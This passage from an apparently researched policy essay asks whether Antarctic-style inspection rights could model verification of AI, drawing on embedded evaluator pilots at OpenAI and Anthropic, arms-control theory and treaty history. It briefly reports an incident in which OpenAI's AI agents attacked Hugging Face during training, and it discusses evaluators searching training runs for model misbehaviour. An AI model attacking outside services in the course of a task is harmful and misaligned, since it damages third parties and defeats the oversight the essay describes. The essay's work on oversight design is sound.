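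A companion report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), shows what this access can achieve. Using the private version of Anthropic's report and other unpublished data, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold. Counting chips could not have led to that judgement. Outsiders have to take much of it on trust, whereas another state can inspect a polar station itself.

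OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, in which it named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company as offering them access, where an assessment needs it, to source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR can test checkpoints from the run and read records of what the model did. An inspector would need this kind of evidence to establish how a company had trained a particular model.

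*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues for access during training. It cites an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The problem arose long before the model was finished, so a test at the end could not have caught it. The argument applies equally to an inspector who visits for a day after training has finished. Apollo Research's own team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026).

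OpenAI keeps much more control over its visitors than an Antarctic station, which cannot reject an inspector or close off a room. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which OpenAI approves each evaluator and decides whether to grant requests for more access. OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce accepts no payment for the work and says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

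Critics have focused on access to people. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the scopes were very narrow and that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. The rules on interviews could make employees less willing to point out problems, and inspectors depend on such help when they do not know where to look.

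None of this is reciprocal open access. The companies chose their evaluators and set different terms, and METR has no comparable models for Anthropic to examine in return. Neither company admitted a competitor or a foreign government. The evaluators also study models and records, and do not search for data centres. An inspector with METR's access might find a forbidden training run in a company's logs, but would need something like the Antarctic right of entry to find a run that the company had carried out elsewhere and left out of the logs.

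## Whether rival states would accept open access to AI facilities

Rival governments have even stronger reasons than AI companies to limit what outsiders can see. An inspector who can confirm that a state is keeping an agreement will usually learn other things too, some of them useful in a war. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this conflict between verifying compliance and protecting secrets is the main obstacle to arms control.

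### Two tests for an agreement

Coe and Vaynman model a bargain between a state that might arm in secret and a rival that wants to prevent it. Both save money and face less risk if they avoid an arms race, and the rival can offer part of that saving as a reward for restraint. For the deal to hold, inspectors must be likely enough to catch a breach that the state is better off complying. But they must not learn so much that their own government would rather exploit the information than keep the deal.

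Leaving out the discount on later payoffs, the condition for deterring a secret breach is:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that inspectors detect an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the saving from the deal, G is the gain from success, and k is the cost of trying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that λ is 10%, S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. The right-hand side is then 4, and inspectors need at least a one-in-three chance of detection. If G doubles to 100, the required chance rises to about 89%. So a government that expected advanced AI to bring a decisive advantage would want inspectors who could detect almost every secret effort.

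More access makes inspectors more likely to detect cheating but also exposes more secrets. If deterring cheating requires more access than the inspected state can safely allow, states cannot reach a deal by bargaining over the number of visits. Coe and Vaynman find that a deal is always possible when inspection exposes no secrets, however strong the temptation to cheat.

Their historical cases fit this pattern. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspectors, because spies and newspapers could track the ships. They failed to limit air forces, which would have required inspections because the same factories could build airliners and bombers. The British Admiralty feared that inspectors would learn how far its stocks of war material had fallen, which its minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

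A state that refuses inspection is not necessarily hiding a violation. Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, yet it went on obstructing inspectors, mainly at his palaces and at the office responsible for his personal security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

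However, the first obstacle may be unwillingness to make a deal rather than secrecy. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that both sides must be open to a deal before enforcement matters. Two rivals may lack an agreement because they can't find a safe form of inspection, or because they don't want limits at all.

### What an inspector might learn

Antarctica passes both tests easily. A hidden base there would bring little military gain, so even occasional visits could deter one. The stations also held few secrets, so each side risked very little by giving a rival "complete freedom of access".

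An AI data centre may run permitted research, commercial products and intelligence work on the same chips. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) lists what a monitor might learn while checking a training run: how quickly a state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national-security work, and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable process. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares missile silos, which are large, fixed and easy to recognise, with fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, places data centres between the two, because they are easy to see but their purpose is hard to determine.

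Even a count of chips could be sensitive. American officials could learn from a count in China how many restricted chips had arrived despite export controls, or how short of them the country was. Chinese officials might worry about that for the same reason the British Admiralty did. American officials would probably worry more about Chinese engineers getting close to the weights of the strongest American models.

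Baker (2023) is more hopeful in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Baker argues that if engineers can develop secure ways to check chips without exposing data, the remaining risks will be no worse than those states accepted in nuclear arms control. The comparison is reasonable for the location of a data centre but weaker for the work inside, because the methods that would protect that work still need years of development.

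### Whether Antarctica opened the way

Press and McGee write that Soviet acceptance of inspection in Antarctica "paved the way" for inspections under the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (the INF Treaty) and the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. The claim is strongest for outer space. Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty, which clearly resembles Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty, opens stations, equipment and vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies to other members on a reciprocal basis, after reasonable advance notice. But the superpowers had again agreed to open a place where neither had much to hide, since Article XII does not cover satellites in orbit, where they already had military equipment.

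The Antarctic example had little visible effect for decades on inspections of weapons on home territory. In 1963, the year of the first Antarctic inspections, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Daley recounts that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the Americans wanted seven. They settled for a treaty that still allowed underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspection.

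In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for intermediate-range missiles, close to what the Antarctic Treaty allows. According to Coe and Vaynman, the Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes.

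The United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty in 1987, once they had found a narrower form of inspection. Each would permanently monitor only one of the other's missile factories. A sensor would show whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Soviet leadership had also decided that its military was resisting inspection largely to hide waste and incompetence. Neither change had much to do with Antarctica. The Antarctic Treaty may have made inspection more familiar to diplomats, but the 28 years between the two treaties suggest that it was not a strong precedent.

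Baker finds better evidence for the value of precedents that are closer to the weapons themselves. The strongest nuclear inspection systems all followed weaker ones. Inspectors checked research reactors before they checked all of a country's nuclear facilities, and intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. By that reasoning, a limited inspection of a few ordinary data centres would be a more useful precedent for AI than 60 years of Antarctic inspections.

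### Access under other treaties

The treaties that Press and McGee mention, together with New START, the 2010 agreement on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, gave inspectors very different rights:

| Agreement | Who inspects | Where they may go | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty | States with a vote | Any station, at any time | At least 63 inspections |
| Outer Space Treaty, Article XII | Member states | Stations and vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies, after notice | No known visit |
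| INF Treaty | The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia | Agreed missile sites, with a permanent presence at one factory in each country | Thirteen years of factory monitoring; both sides later abandoned the treaty |
| New START | The United States and Russia | Agreed nuclear weapon sites | Russia halted inspections in 2022 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | International staff | Declared sites routinely, and other sites on challenge | Thousands of routine inspections, but no challenge inspection |

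The factory monitoring was continuous, unlike Antarctic inspections. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, describe how thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. An Antarctic inspector may enter any room but leaves after a few hours, whereas the inspectors at Votkinsk saw much less of the site but were always there. Continuous monitoring would suit a data centre better because a forbidden training run can begin and end between visits.

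Inspectors' access to nuclear weapons sites also broke down. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that Russia stopped New START inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. The United States then revoked Russian inspectors' visas. Yet in January 2026 the staff of Russia's Progress station in Antarctica admitted an American team without reported difficulty. The contrast fits Coe and Vaynman's theory, although Russia cited the war rather than espionage as its reason.

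Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state that it suspects of a breach. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) would carry it out. A suspicious state can also take the gentler route of asking the OPCW's Executive Council to clarify the matter, then seeking a special session of all members if its doubts remain after 60 days.

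No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have requested one in April 2018, after a chemical attack in Douma, instead of launching air strikes. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think states hold back when the suspected violator has a powerful protector. A government may also fear that an inspection would find nothing and so clear a guilty state.

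The OPCW's staff have nevertheless formally accused a member of breaking its treaty, which no Antarctic body has done. In 2020, Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* reported that OPCW investigators had found "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syrian government forces carried out several chemical attacks in March 2017. The staff had never before formally accused a member of using chemical weapons, and they reached the finding through a special investigation team, without a challenge inspection.

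### National inspectors or a standing inspectorate

In a June 2026 analysis, Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control agreements from 1959 to 2015, using a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden. In bilateral treaties, 95% of the mechanisms relied on the two states inspecting each other, and 4.9% used inspectors from an institution. In multilateral treaties, 47.4% used institutional inspectors.

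They attribute the difference mainly to the difficulty of coordination. Two governments can arrange visits to each other, but hundreds of separate arrangements would be unmanageable. Governments also find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as politically motivated. Institutions were eight to nine times as likely to use remote monitoring, such as the cameras and seals that the International Atomic Energy Agency keeps at nuclear sites.

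The figures show what negotiators chose rather than what worked. They also count mechanisms, so an agreement with many inspection clauses affects the result more than one with few. Even in multilateral treaties, slightly more than half of the mechanisms did not use institutional inspectors.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new permanent inspectorate for AI. It would continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports and patterns in cloud computing, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. An unexplained anomaly in computing could automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no government would have to accuse another. The researchers do not address whether the United States and China would agree to such a treaty.

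They also expect trouble staffing the inspectorate. Inspectors at the nuclear and chemical agencies earn roughly $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. The inspectorate would also have to keep revising its procedures, because AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

A large advantage of national inspectors is that, once a treaty gives them access, their government can send them without anyone else's consent. The United States chose its own inspection targets in Antarctica in January 2026, but the Antarctic Consultative Meeting has never appointed the inspectors that the Environmental Protocol allows. An international AI body could stall in the same way if its members had to approve each inspection or could block its budget. A government would also be more likely to trust its own engineers than an international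 body's to judge whether a rival's chips were genuine.

The host would see those engineers as potential spies. Coe and Vaynman note that a neutral monitor could, in principle, report only whether a state was complying and keep everything else secret. Both sides would have to trust the monitor, and the infiltration of the inspection teams in Iraq shows why they might not. A standing body could do the routine monitoring while each government kept a right to send its own inspectors if the body failed to act. Rivals would find that right the hardest part to accept.

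### How better monitoring could make agreement harder

Daley argues that better technology can make agreement less likely. The argument concerns a limited bargain in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and let monitors check them. Both could continue developing AI, and each would get some warning of what the other was doing.

Even a narrow report could reveal more than its designers intended. Repeated confirmations about chip use, combined with satellite images, power data and job advertisements, might show how often a laboratory runs experiments. A rival could also store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI. The monitored state would therefore offer less data, leaving more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the rival state could use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks, and the fear of spying would grow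 again.

Technical evidence alone cannot settle how much doubt is acceptable. In 1963, neither three nor seven inspections a year was a scientific threshold. Opponents of a test ban also stressed that a state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. The technique was real, but nobody knew how practical it would be. Daley expects similar disputes over how large an undeclared training run monitors must be able to detect.

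Technology has also made agreement easier in the past. Satellites allowed the superpowers to count missile silos without entering each other's bases, and the sensor at Votkinsk let inspectors check one thing while revealing almost nothing else. Monitoring helps when it improves the chance of catching a breach more than it exposes other secrets. Daley acknowledges that it is still unknown whether AI monitoring can do that against a determined state. The proposed safeguard, "filterability", would let the inspected state verify what monitors had collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other secrets in six small verification tasks, but nobody has shown that the approach works for a whole monitoring system.

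### Companies and managed access

Governments or their national programmes run most Antarctic stations, but private companies own many of the largest data centres. A government would need domestic laws to make those companies admit inspectors. There is a precedent in the chemical industry, where OPCW inspectors had visited more than 2,000 industrial sites by mid-2014.

Private ownership could make inspection easier in one respect. Coe and Vaynman expect fewer security risks at civilian facilities that play no part in defence. That advantage disappears if a cloud company runs military or intelligence work in the same building. The company would also have trade secrets to protect from competitors in the inspector's country. Wasil and colleagues report that the United States rejected a method of verifying the ban on biological weapons partly because of similar concerns about proprietary information.

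*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests making access to advanced chips depend on accepting oversight. National regulators would first collect reports on how companies use their data centres, and an international agency could later test audits and inspections. Companies and countries that cannot get chips any other way might accept these terms. China would have less reason to accept them if Chinese manufacturers could replace the restricted chips.

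The usual compromise is "managed access", in which the host may hide sensitive things but must still show that it is complying. During a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers, but it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in another way. Inspectors at a chemical plant may still be able to take a sample with the control screens covered, whereas logging off the computers at a data centre would remove most of the evidence about what the chips had been doing.

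AI inspectors would therefore need a narrow check on the computing itself. Belfield describes one proposal in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not respond in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about what it is computing. However, a late response would only be a reason to investigate further.

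Negotiators could also exclude military sites. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had thorough monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants but, according to Coe and Vaynman, none at military bases. They defend such gaps because a state may reject perfect transparency, and imperfect monitoring can be enough for a deal. The gap could be much more serious with AI, because a government could install the same chips at an exempt military site and carry out the forbidden training there. The agreement would therefore need another way to limit how many chips reached such sites.

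### What the United States and China have agreed

Washington and Beijing have agreed to talk about AI but have announced no inspections. After Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September 2026, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), which listed a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. It mentioned no limits on AI development and no right to enter a data centre. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

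The incident channel resembles Antarctic advance notice more than inspection, because each government would decide what to tell the other. It also lacks the detail of the Antarctic rules. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Xi and President Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how this would work.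 Open access to data centres would be a poor way to check compliance, because the decisions would be made in command posts and weapons.

The US and Chinese governments remain far apart on chips. In the week of the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent says American laboratories must keep their technological lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He also suggests that China is probably many years behind in making its own chips.

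A government that expects to stay ahead has little reason to accept monitoring. Daley argues that if a lead in AI could become permanent, the leader would not want to give its rival any warning, even though the rival might welcome it. The country behind has reason to refuse an agreement that would preserve the other's advantage. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, draws a similar lesson from the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control. According to one study in Hatz's review, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

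Both governments might still accept limited monitoring if neither was confident of a lasting lead and both feared a surprise. They could begin with technical tests before agreeing on any limits. Scientists spent two decades developing and trying out methods of detecting nuclear tests, which negotiators later used in the 1996 test-ban treaty. Daley thinks AI would need much shorter cycles of development and testing, and suggests starting with parallel national or unofficial exercises to learn what each monitoring method detects and what confidential information it exposes. Neither government would have to open a working data centre to the other for these. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December 2026.
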